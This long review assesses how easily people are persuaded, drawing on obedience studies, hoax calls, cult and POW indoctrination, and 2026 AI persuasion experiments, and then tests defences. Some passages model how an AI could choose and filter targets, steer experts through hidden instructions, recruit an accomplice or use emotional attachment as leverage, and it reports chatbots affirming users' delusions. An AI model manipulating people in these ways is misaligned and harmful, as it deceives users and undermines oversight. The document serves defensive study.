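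The obedient volunteers also didn't need to be devoted to science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 recordings of the sessions and found that no fully obedient volunteer had followed the memory-test procedure throughout. These volunteers broke the rules on 48.4% of their shocks, often by reading out the next question while the victim was screaming. Volunteers who later refused had broken them on 30.6%.

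Many people may have found it too awkward to refuse to the experimenter's face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's versions in which an average of 55% of volunteers went to the end when stopping meant a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11% when it did not. The experimenter's fourth phrase was the only real order, and it reportedly always led to refusal. It also contradicted an earlier promise that volunteers could leave whenever they liked.

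### The hoax telephone calls

Milgram's victim was only acting, but a series of hoax phone calls in the United States caused people real harm without the caller ever entering the building.

For about ten years from 1994, a man claiming to be a police officer phoned restaurants and shops and told managers that an employee had stolen something. He said no officer was free, so the manager would have to search the suspect. Detectives attributed at least 70 strip searches in as many as 30 states to one caller, according to WHAS11, a Kentucky television station. A jury acquitted the only man police charged.

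In the worst known case, in April 2004, the caller controlled people in the back office of a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, for three and a half hours. He gave the assistant manager a vague description, which she matched to an 18-year-old employee, and said he had her boss on another line. He asked her to search the employee, then to take the employee's clothes, and then to find someone she trusted to keep watch. A cook refused to take part but left without raising the alarm. The assistant manager's fiancé obeyed the caller for about two hours and sexually assaulted the employee. A maintenance worker then refused, and the assistant manager became suspicious and rang her boss, who had been asleep and had not spoken to any police officer.

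Of the four people the caller tried to put in charge of the employee, two obeyed him and two refused. One refusal changed nothing, but the other led someone to check the story, which ended the hoax. Other calls ended similarly. In Idaho in 1999, a colleague walked in and challenged the "officer" on the phone, and in Florida in 2003, another manager came in to fetch some keys.

We don't know how often the caller failed, because failed calls seldom make the news. In Salt Lake City in 2003, he got an Applebee's supervisor to search a waitress, but staff at two other local branches dismissed him, according to Deseret News' *Restaurant falls for strip search prank* (2003). In a separate hoax about fire-suppression systems, staff at two restaurants set off the systems and had to close for the night, while a third refused, according to Restaurant Business' *This week's restaurant nightmares*. These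 success rates of one in three and two in three are surely too high, since both stories became news only because somebody complied.

The legal blog Overlawyered, in *Update on Ogborn v. McDonald's* (2009), says that the caller would ring dozens of restaurants until someone believed him. If he succeeded once in every 30 calls, his 70 searches would have taken about 2,100 calls, or four a week for ten years, which one determined person with a phone card could manage. The calls are therefore strong evidence that some ordinary managers will do terrible things when a caller tells them to, but we can learn almost nothing from them about what share would.

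### Recruiting for the Unification Church

People who join a religious movement full-time give up a job, a home and often their friends, and the recruiter has to keep them persuaded for years. The Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies, had a reputation in the 1970s for brainwashing young people. The sociologist Eileen Barker used counts to test whether that reputation was deserved in *The making of a moonie* (1984).

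Of 1,000 people who attended one of the church's residential workshops in 1979, about 90% had no further involvement. Between 8% and 10% joined for more than a week (summaries of the book differ), and roughly 4% were still full-time members two years later. These people had already agreed to attend, so members must have recruited a far smaller share of everyone they approached in the street.

The church had many techniques for winning recruits. Hosts never left guests alone and showered them with compliments, according to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984). The New York Review of Books describes one recruit at the church's camp in Boonville, California, who could phone home only once, with a member listening in. He was working for the church full-time within about six weeks.

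*Psychological induction into the large-group*, a psychiatric study of the church's 21-day programme, reports when guests dropped out. After the first two days, 71% left. Those who stayed already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed. Of the original guests, 9% eventually joined. They had weaker ties to people outside the group than those who dropped out late, but their belief and affection for the group were no stronger. Weak outside ties may have made joining easier, because fewer people were expecting these guests back, but the study can't establish that the ties caused them to join.

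Talking to another doubter could undo the recruiters' work. One guest at a workshop in Barrytown, New York, joined four others who met secretly late at night to smoke and share their impressions. Within two more days they openly refused to follow the rules. The guest still had trouble leaving. The hosts promised to call a taxi but never did, and then the guest's backpack disappeared.

A 4% rate is far too low for brainwashing in the popular sense. But one critic of the church thought it remarkably high, because only about 1% of the audience at Billy Graham's mass meetings answers the call to come forward, and those who do then go home to ordinary lives. Gaining 40 full-time workers from 1,000 workshop guests is a good result for a movement.

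### Indoctrinating prisoners of war

Chinese forces in the Korean War had more control over their prisoners than a cult has over its guests. They held some men for more than two years, made them attend political classes, controlled their letters and rewarded those who cooperated. When the war ended in 1953, prisoners who did not want to go home got 90 days in a neutral compound to reconsider. Twenty-one Americans and one Briton still chose to stay with their former captors. More than 3,500 Americans went home, so about 0.6% of the American prisoners refused.

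Several of the 21 later changed their minds. Samuel Hawkins, the youngest, returned in 1957, and Clarence Adams in 1966. Indoctrination may not have been the only reason they had refused to go home. Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, spoke of wanting to escape racism in the United States.

The figure understates the captors' influence, because many more prisoners cooperated in smaller ways, such as signing peace appeals. But the captors could also starve and punish prisoners, which is force rather than persuasion. Since so few prisoners converted even then, it is harder to believe that talk alone could reliably convert people.

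### When pressure works

People complied most when they were cut off from others, had already agreed to something slightly smaller, and were asked in real time by an apparent authority. The evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others.

The best evidence is about isolation. Obedience in Milgram's laboratory fell from 62.5% to 10% when two fellow volunteers refused, and the hoax calls tended to fail once somebody outside the conversation got involved. One dissenter may not be enough, though. Some of Burger's participants watched one other person refuse, and contrary to his expectation, this did not make them less obedient.

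Prestige mattered less to obedience than one might think. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, 47.5% of participants still went to the maximum voltage. When he put a supposed fellow volunteer in charge of choosing the shocks, 11 of 20 people obeyed. In the pooled analysis, obedience depended most on whether somebody gave clear instructions to increase the voltage, and nearly everyone stopped early when nobody did.

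Distance from the authority also reduced obedience, but Milgram's absent experimenter left people alone to carry out the task. The hoax caller directed everything by telephone and kept talking. An AI on a call could also keep talking for as long as the target stayed on the line, so having no body may limit it less than Milgram's result suggests.

It is plausible that people go further when led in small steps, but the case for this is weaker. Each of Milgram's switches was only 15 volts above the last, so a volunteer who had pressed the ninth had no obvious reason to refuse the tenth. The hoax caller also escalated gradually. But Milgram used the same row of switches throughout, so we can't know from his experiments how many people would have gone straight to 450 volts.

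These ingredients get people to act while the pressure lasts, but none seems to convert them. The church and the Chinese army found that most people reverted once they had somewhere else to go. AI's effect on opinions similarly faded within months. An AI would therefore struggle to get an accomplice to keep a secret for a year, unless it could stay in touch with that person the whole time.

### Are people hard to fool?

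In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues from evolution that people are much less gullible than these famous cases suggest. If listeners had regularly lost out by believing what others told them, they would have stopped listening, and communication would have died out. People must therefore have evolved ways to filter what they hear. Mercier, Dan Sperber and others call this filtering epistemic vigilance.

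People can be vigilant in this sense without being constantly suspicious. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to lie. When they are tired or distracted, Mercier argues, they tend to fall back on their existing views rather than believe whatever they hear. He concludes that mass persuasion mostly fails, and succeeds mainly when it tells people what they were already inclined to think. Many false beliefs also do no harm to the people who hold them, because those people never act on them.

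Opponents of this view can point to fraud and cults. Callers posing as American tax officials have threatened people with arrest unless they immediately pay thousands of dollars, often in gift cards. People pay even though the tax authority doesn't accept gift cards and a moment's thought or one phone call would reveal the trick. Opponents can argue that most of us are open to some persuader, and that those who have never been fooled have been lucky in whom they met.

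The average results support Mercier. About 70% of people did not develop a false memory even when the story seemed to come from their own family, 90% of workshop guests went home, and so did over 99% of American prisoners. According to the tax authority, more than a million Americans had received the fake tax calls by March 2016, and reported losses totaled about $29 million, or $28 for each person called. If a typical victim lost $5,000, about 0.6% of those called paid. Some victims may have been too ashamed to report their losses, but even if there were five times as many victims, they would be only 3% of those called.

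Milgram's results are weaker evidence against Mercier than they seem. Trusting a respectable university is usually sensible, and a volunteer who reasoned that Yale would not let anybody die in its laboratory was right, and the victim came to no harm. The restaurant managers applied the same kind of reasoning to a police officer, but the caller was only pretending to be one. He faked the signs that their vigilance relies on and kept them too busy to check, so he did not need to overcome that vigilance.

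So a population can be sensibly vigilant and still contain people whom a good impostor can talk into almost anything. These two views conflict only over whether nearly everyone is open to *some* persuader. We can't tell from the figures, because almost all of these people faced only one persuader, once. If each movement could recruit 4% of people, independently of the others, then 56% would join at least one of 20 movements (1 − 0.96²⁰). If the same lonely 4% would join all of them, the other 96% would join none. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody has measured how much the groups overlap.

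### Choosing the target

The average matters much less for a persuader who can choose whom to approach. The hoax caller just needed to find the few managers on whom his method worked, and each refusal took only a few minutes.

A persuader can also let the targets sort themselves. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 are susceptible to a serious request, and that 95% of those 50 would grant it while nobody else would. Someone who asks all 1,000 succeeds less than 5% of the time. Now suppose the persuader first makes a small request, which 90% of the susceptible people accept and 10% of the others do. Repeating this with two more small requests gives:

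| Small requests passed | Susceptible people left | Others left | Success rate of the serious request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 1 | 45 | 95 | 31% |
| 2 | 41 | 10 | 77% |
| 3 | 36 | 1 | 93% |

Filtering out people who are unlikely to agree raises a persuader's success rate without making the persuader any more persuasive. Three small requests would filter people less well than three independent tests, because someone may agree to all three for the same irrelevant reason, such as boredom. But even one filter can raise the rate. The Unification Church's programme recruited 9% of all its guests and about 31% of those who stayed after the first two days (9 of every 29).

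Implausible scam emails may work in the same way. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that fraudsters profit from telling an absurd story because sceptics delete it at once and only the most trusting people reply. So while small escalating steps may make a person more willing to go on, they can also reveal who was willing all along. It is hard to tell from the outside which has happened.

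Filtering doesn't help a persuader who needs one particular person, and each extra attempt could expose the plan. That risk did not stop the hoax caller. Staff at the two Utah restaurants saw through him and dismissed his demands, but sheriff's deputies learned of those calls only after he had succeeded at a third restaurant. According to Roth, in *Court Upholds $6 Million McDonald's Strip Search Verdict*, McDonald's restaurants alone had received more than 30 such calls over ten years by 2004, and the manager in Mount Washington still believed the caller.

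## Who is easier to persuade, and does anyone resist entirely?

Nobody has found a sizeable group of people that persuasion does not move. Groups that differ in age, politics or education tend to shift by fairly similar amounts on average, and experts are not clearly an exception. Some individuals shift much more than average, including a few who have acted on delusions that a chatbot encouraged. Others may be impossible to persuade, but the usual experiments cannot identify them.

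### Trait, topic or moment

If persuadability is a stable trait, someone who gives way easily on one subject should also tend to give way on others. Researchers can check this by having the same people hold conversations on several unrelated subjects. Suppose each person's shift is the sum of an average m, a personal tendency a that stays the same across subjects, and a remainder b that differs every time. The correlation between a person's shifts in two conversations is then

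Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(b)).

If the personal tendency has a standard deviation of 5 points and the remainder one of 20, the correlation is 25/425, or about 0.06. People can still differ substantially at this correlation, though most researchers would dismiss a number that small. If the average shift is 14 points, people two standard deviations above the mean in this tendency would typically move 24 points, and people two below it only 4. So a persuader who observed someone in hundreds of conversations could learn something useful about how easily that person is persuaded, even though a single conversation reveals almost nothing.

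There is more direct evidence that the topic matters. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote one of the three worse options. These advisers raised preference for that option by up to 38 percentage points when the decision was financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, but by at most 20 when it was emotional, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. This may be because people know more about their friends than about fitness trackers. Akbulut and colleagues likewise had much more success with invented investment funds than with health supplements.

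How easily someone is persuaded also depends on timing. A scam message about a missed delivery works best on somebody who is waiting for a parcel. An AI that talks to a person every day could wait until they are worried, rushed or undecided, whereas experimenters usually get one conversation, at a time they choose.

### Comparing one group with another

The AI's effect in a group is how far it moves that group's members compared with a control group. Its lead is the gap between that effect and the effect of human persuaders. These can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example:

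| | AI's effect (points) | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Group B | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Group A is much easier for AI to persuade, but AI has the larger lead in Group B because humans do so badly there.

The most detailed subgroup results compare AI with human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants by 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which gave 49 overlapping groups. AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them, with leads between 3.3 and 9.0 points. This is good evidence that AI's advantage does not depend on one unusual kind of listener. The comparison does not show which groups AI persuades most easily. AI's lead was too small to detect in the other four groups, but this does not mean that their members resisted persuasion.

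Only two of the 14 characteristics clearly changed AI's lead over humans, after a correction for the chance results that so many tests would produce. The first was people's initial view of the policy. AI led by 8.7 points among those who began fairly opposed (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and by 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable (at the 75th). Part of this gap arises because someone who already agrees at 90 out of 100 can move up only 10 points, whoever is persuading them. The second was knowledge of the issue, with AI leading by 7.0 points among people who knew less and by 5.4 among those who knew more. This difference is modest, and perhaps arises because better-informed people had already heard many of the facts that AI relies on.

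Older research did measure how much political messages change people's views. The political scientist Alexander Coppock, with Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, ran 59 experiments on American campaign advertisements, mostly from the 2016 presidential race, with about 34,000 participants. On average, the advertisements raised or lowered a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver", according to the title of their 2020 paper.

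In his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock extends the argument to other kinds of message. He reanalyzes many survey experiments and finds that people on opposite sides of an issue usually move in the same direction, by similar amounts, when they get the same information. If supporters of a policy go from 70 to 75 on a 100-point scale, opponents might go from 30 to 35. Both camps have moved, but the gap between them is unchanged, which can look like stubbornness. He finds little sign of a backlash, in which people respond to an opposing argument by holding their original view more strongly.

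This makes it less likely that some political camp or social class is immune to persuasion. But when an advertisement barely moves anyone, groups have little room to differ. A conversation that shifts people by 14 points on average could move one group by 25 points and another by 3. Coppock's results are also averages, so they are consistent with every group containing the same mix of easily persuaded and stubborn people.

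### Age, knowledge and personality

It seems obvious that intelligent people should be harder to persuade, but the psychologist William McGuire argued in the 1960s that intelligence works in two ways. To be persuaded, a person must first take in the message and then yield to it, so

P(persuaded) = P(takes it in) × P(yields, having taken it in).

Intelligence raises the chance that a listener will follow an argument and lowers the chance that they will then agree with it. With a complicated argument, a highly intelligent listener might have a 90% chance of following it and a 20% chance of then agreeing, or 18% overall. An average listener might have chances of 60% and 40% (24% overall), and a listener of low intelligence 20% and 70% (14% overall). In this example, the average listener is the easiest to persuade.

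Rhodes and Wood pooled the available experiments in 1992 and found this hump for self-esteem, with moderate self-esteem making people easier to influence than low or high self-esteem. More intelligent people were simply harder to influence. If McGuire was right about the mechanism, AI could weaken the accidental protection people get from not understanding an argument, because a chatbot can explain its case again in plainer words until the listener follows it.

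Need for cognition is psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys thinking hard. People who score high on it are influenced more by the quality of an argument, while those who score low rely more on cues such as the speaker's credentials. Neither group is generally immune to persuasion. The trait mainly affects which message works, and the same AI can give one person a detailed argument and sound authoritative to another.

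The evidence on age is mixed. Visser and Krosnick reported in 1998 that attitudes change most easily in early and late adulthood and least easily in middle age. In fraud reports to the US Federal Trade Commission, people in their twenties have been more likely than people in their seventies to say they lost money, although the older victims typically lost more. These reports are a poor guide to who is easiest to fool, because they depend on whom scammers approach and which victims report the fraud.

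Psychologists have also tried to measure susceptibility directly. The Susceptibility to Persuasion-II scale, which Modic, Anderson and Palomäki published in 2018, has 54 questions on matters such as self-control, the wish to be consistent and attitudes to advertising. It relies on people to describe themselves accurately. The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, designed for police interviews, measures behaviour instead. The tester reads out a story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading, then says that the person has made mistakes and repeats the questions. The score combines how often the person accepts a misleading suggestion with how often they change an answer under pressure. Such a score may help to predict who will give way in a police station, but it does not guarantee how someone will respond to a chatbot that asks for their password.

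### Experts

Experts might resist persuasion better because they know their field and have a professional reputation to protect. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts delegate work to an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that post, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what.

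Each expert spent about an hour analyzing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand or end a subsidized advice service for its members. The analysis involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
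| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight them | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Expand it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin toss settled which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

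On the first four decisions, the experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 50%, so the effect of the coin toss that determined the agent's option is more informative. That effect was 72 percentage points. Assuming nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent advised, the toss decided 72% of these choices. In the other 28%, the expert would have chosen the same option whichever way the coin landed, and the agent happened to favour that option about half the time. These matches account for the remaining 14% of choices that agreed with the agent.

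In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the experiment. In 39% of them, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. Some switching would have happened anyway, but they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch than when the agent agreed with them. Having a view beforehand therefore seems to help people resist a little, though most of these experts still gave theirs up when the agent disagreed.

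The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which could be chance in a sample of 50. But it may not have needed to argue about the recommendation at all. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the coin tosses for the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An AI that wanted a particular conclusion could therefore focus on the dull technical choices that lead to it.

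Afterwards, 77% of participants justified their choices with at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six guessed the researchers were interested in AI's influence, but none suspected a coin toss. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that participants who were more experienced, better educated or less trusting of AI were not reliably better at resisting. But with only 50 participants, the researchers could have missed a fairly large difference.

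Following the agent was reasonable. According to the Chinese report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious errors, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Someone who has just watched an assistant write better code than their own has some reason to accept its advice on weighting. The options were also close enough that an expert lost nothing by agreeing.

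Several features of the study limit what we can infer about reliability. The experts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The study used only one task, with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Most importantly, the agent did not try to persuade anyone of an answer that was clearly wrong. Even on these easy requests, an AI that needed all four technical decisions to go its way would succeed only about 55% of the time (0.86⁴) if the decisions were independent.

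*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) points to earlier research that also suggests expertise gives limited protection. In a 1980s experiment, the asking price of a house swayed estate agents' valuations about as much as students', but the agents were more likely to deny having used it. In another study, the most skilled readers of mammograms did worse on difficult cases when they had an automated aid. Experts may still be much better than other people at rejecting a plain error in their own field, but valuing a house and choosing a statistical method are matters of judgement, where even a good expert has no correct answer to check against.

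### Delusions that chatbots reinforce

At the other extreme from reluctant experts, some people lose touch with reality with a chatbot's help. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking with ChatGPT, as Hill and Freedman reported in The New York Times that August. He started with a question about pi and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He wrote to warn government agencies. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his discovery was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in it after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not true.

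On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion on the app Replika, which called his plan "very wise". A British court found that he had been psychotic and in 2023 sentenced him to nine years. He had brought the plan to the chatbot himself, so we cannot know whether he would have gone to Windsor without its encouragement.

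These cases show that people have taken drastic steps after long conversations in which a chatbot encouraged them. But they were accidents, like Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient, so they are weak evidence that an AI could choose a person and deliberately lead them to take such steps. The chatbots mostly agreed with the men's own ideas, which is easier than persuading someone to adopt an idea that serves the AI's goals.

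We also cannot learn from cases in the news how common this is, so researchers have searched large numbers of conversations. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports on an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. About one in 1,300 (roughly 1,150 conversations) showed signs of what researchers call reality distortion, in which the AI leads the user towards false beliefs. About one in 6,000 (roughly 250) showed signs of action distortion, in which it leads them to act against their own values. Anthropic emphasizes that the AI's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases. However, the people affected at first rated these conversations positively, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, so their complaints would not have revealed the problem.

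These rates are per conversation rather than per person. If every conversation carried the same risk, somebody who had 300 in a year would have about a 21% chance of at least one with signs of reality distortion (1 − (1,299/1,300)³⁰⁰). More likely, a small number of people have many such conversations and everyone else has almost none, in which case the typical user's risk is much lower.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or around 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which would be 2.7 million people in a population of that size. Many of the people OpenAI counted would therefore have been ill even without ChatGPT. Neither company's figures measure how many people a chatbot has made delusional, or how many it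 has made worse.

### Loneliness and attachment

Lonely people may be at higher risk simply because they have fewer people to ask for a second opinion. Brooks recovered after consulting another chatbot, and outsiders ended several of the telephone hoaxes in American restaurants. Using AI may itself reduce contact with others. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. Those who took the longer break met more people in person and became slightly less lonely, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI. Most participants had used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the effect did not require a chatbot that posed as a friend.

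*Social Junk Food* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post about a paper in Nature Human Behaviour, reports that among people who use chatbots as companions, those who confide in them most have the lowest well-being, especially if they have few people to talk to. Confiding in a chatbot may make people unhappy, or unhappy people may confide more. Either way, a companion AI will have the most personal information about some of its least happy users.

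The best experiment on how attachment develops is a four-week trial with about 2,000 UK adults by researchers at AISI and elsewhere. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues published it in 2025 as part of *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They directly adjusted a model's internal activity to turn its tendency to seek a relationship up or down by degrees, and randomly assigned people to different settings. As Gausen reported, a moderate setting produced the most attachment. Participants were also more inclined to see a relationship-seeking AI as a friend than as a tool. A month of regular conversation brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

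The researchers assigned the settings at random, so this is strong evidence that the way a company designs a chatbot can make people more attached to it. It is less certain that four weeks can produce a bond an AI could exploit. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots but that the evidence falls short of true psychological attachment or addiction. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a company changes their AI companion's personality. Someone who would grieve for a chatbot might do a lot to keep it, so threatening to take it away could become a way to pressure them.

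### Is anyone immune?

Experiments could easily overlook people whom no argument would move. Suppose 1% of the population is immune and everyone else shifts by 14 points on average. The overall average would then be 13.9 points, which an experiment couldn't distinguish from 14. Even if a fifth of people were immune, the others would only have to shift by 17.5 points for the average to be 14. To detect immune people by comparing groups, researchers would need to guess in advance what those people have in common, and it may be harder to measure than age or education.

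Researchers also can't quickly tell whether a particular person is immune to persuasion, because someone who refuses once may agree to a different argument, or to the same argument on a worse day. Even if everyone had the same 20% chance of giving in on each independent attempt, about 11% of people would refuse ten times in a row and look immune. Researchers would need many more attempts to distinguish such luck from real resistance, and by then the participants might have learned to distrust the persuader.

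When an AI makes a serious request, the people it most needs to persuade may be a handful of security officers, judges or heads of laboratories. No experiment on AI persuasion has included enough of them to analyze as a subgroup.

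## Which defences work?

Several defences cut the effect of today's AI persuaders roughly in half, but none has reliably removed it. A short warning roughly halves the effect on political opinions, and a second AI that watches the conversation reduces it by at least as much for some choices, such as which fund to invest in. Labelling a message as AI-written makes no measurable difference. A much better persuader could weaken most of these defences. Defences that still work when the target is completely convinced are the most likely to remain effective.

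### Warnings

Forewarning means telling people beforehand that someone will try to persuade them. People who expect this look for what the speaker has left out and argue back in their heads.

Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Some participants read a warning of a few sentences before a political chat with an AI. It explained that chatbots can sound confident, that someone can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. The warning cut the AI's effect on opinions by 48%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The absolute reduction was small, about two points on housing policy and three on other issues, because these conversations had not changed opinions much. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The warning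 did not noticeably reduce people's trust in AI generally.

A more explicit warning also worked against a stronger persuader. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some first saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 among people who saw no card. Those who saw the card reported arguing back more, and they sent slightly more messages than the others, so they did not protect themselves by leaving early.

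Warnings may be less effective against good evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 10.9 points among those who got no warning and by 9.1 among those who knew the AI would try to change their minds, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from warnings, but it suggests they are unlikely to halve the AI's effect. The AI's facts seem to account for most of that effect, because belief fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence. This is good when the AI is right, but an AI that could invent equally convincing evidence might also persuade people despite a warning.

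A better persuader might also agree with the warning, disclose its goal, and win trust by being candid. Warnings may become less effective as people get used to them. Unlike a general warning, a card that quotes the AI's instructions protects people only if whoever runs the AI fills it in honestly, which a hostile operator would not do.

### Labels

Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. But people can't learn the chatbot's goal from such a label.

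Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a prominent label alongside their more explicit card. People who saw only the label shifted by 13.1 points, about the same as those who saw nothing, and the researchers ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label gave people little new information. Even without it, at least 98% realized they were talking to an AI, and three in ten falsely remembered seeing a label.

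The same holds for written messages, where readers might be less sure who the author is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that messages about policy moved readers by an average of 9.7 points. Nearly 95% of people who saw a label believed it, but the label did not significantly change how far they moved. Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if the label named an AI as the author. In another, participants rated the AI as less competent but were just as willing to follow its advice. People may therefore rate an AI poorly when a researcher asks about it and still be persuaded by it.

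Even a label that reveals a motive can fail. In the shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), some people learned that the chatbot would promote certain products, each of which carried a "Sponsored" tag. The researchers suspect that shoppers noticed the tags but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Labels may still help people who would otherwise think they were dealing with a human, for instance on the telephone. But they offer no obvious protection against a persuader whose arguments work even on people who know it is an AI.

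### Practice against weak arguments

William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people could build resistance to persuasion as they do to a disease, by first meeting a weakened form of it. He and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on beliefs that students had rarely heard questioned, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students who read no attack on these beliefs rated them at 12.6 on a 15-point scale, and those who read one rated them at 6.6. After an attack, students who had earlier practised on objections and their rebuttals rated the beliefs at 10.3, while those who had seen only supporting arguments rated them at 7.4. Practising on objections therefore prevented about 60% of the drop, compared with about 13% for seeing only supporting arguments.

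This is called inoculation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that it also helps against arguments people have not practised on. Researchers have since moved from inoculating people against particular arguments to inoculating them against general tricks, such as scapegoating and false choices. One team showed 90-second lessons before YouTube videos to about 5.4 million users.

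People who recognize a trick can still fall for it, though. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation helped people identify it. The training helped them tell true claims from false ones only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* by Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) is the most direct test of a defence against AI persuaders. Participants played a game in which they acted as a language model in training and learned how such models come to produce persuasive text. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then encountered an AI that asked for a charity donation, asked for money for no good reason, or recommended a hotel. The game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of untrained people would agree to a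 request, about 37% of trained people would. With only 274 participants, however, the share of trained people who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 49%.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also briefed some people on five manipulative techniques before they planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used all five. The briefed group followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions about 60% of the time, compared with 72% for the unbriefed group. With 30 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

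Inoculation trains people to resist manipulative tricks by showing them weakened examples. If a far more capable AI persuaded people in ways that nobody had seen before, trainers would have no examples to use. This training would also do little against an AI that persuades mainly with relevant facts.

### Noticing falsehoods and learning from them

People could protect themselves by catching an AI's false claims, but the weak link between inaccurate claims and suspicion in the British experiments suggests that they rarely do. They rarely ask for proof either. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which an on-screen tool had told people that their chatbot might be manipulating them. People asked for sources or proof in about 1% of their messages, and 40% of their messages showed no resistance at all. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues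 gave people a button for flagging manipulative messages, 80% never flagged one. Flattery was especially hard to catch. People flagged it 4% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77% of the time.

People can still resist some bad advice. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants followed Claude's advice 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. They could often rely on what they already knew, which helps less when an AI talks about something unfamiliar.

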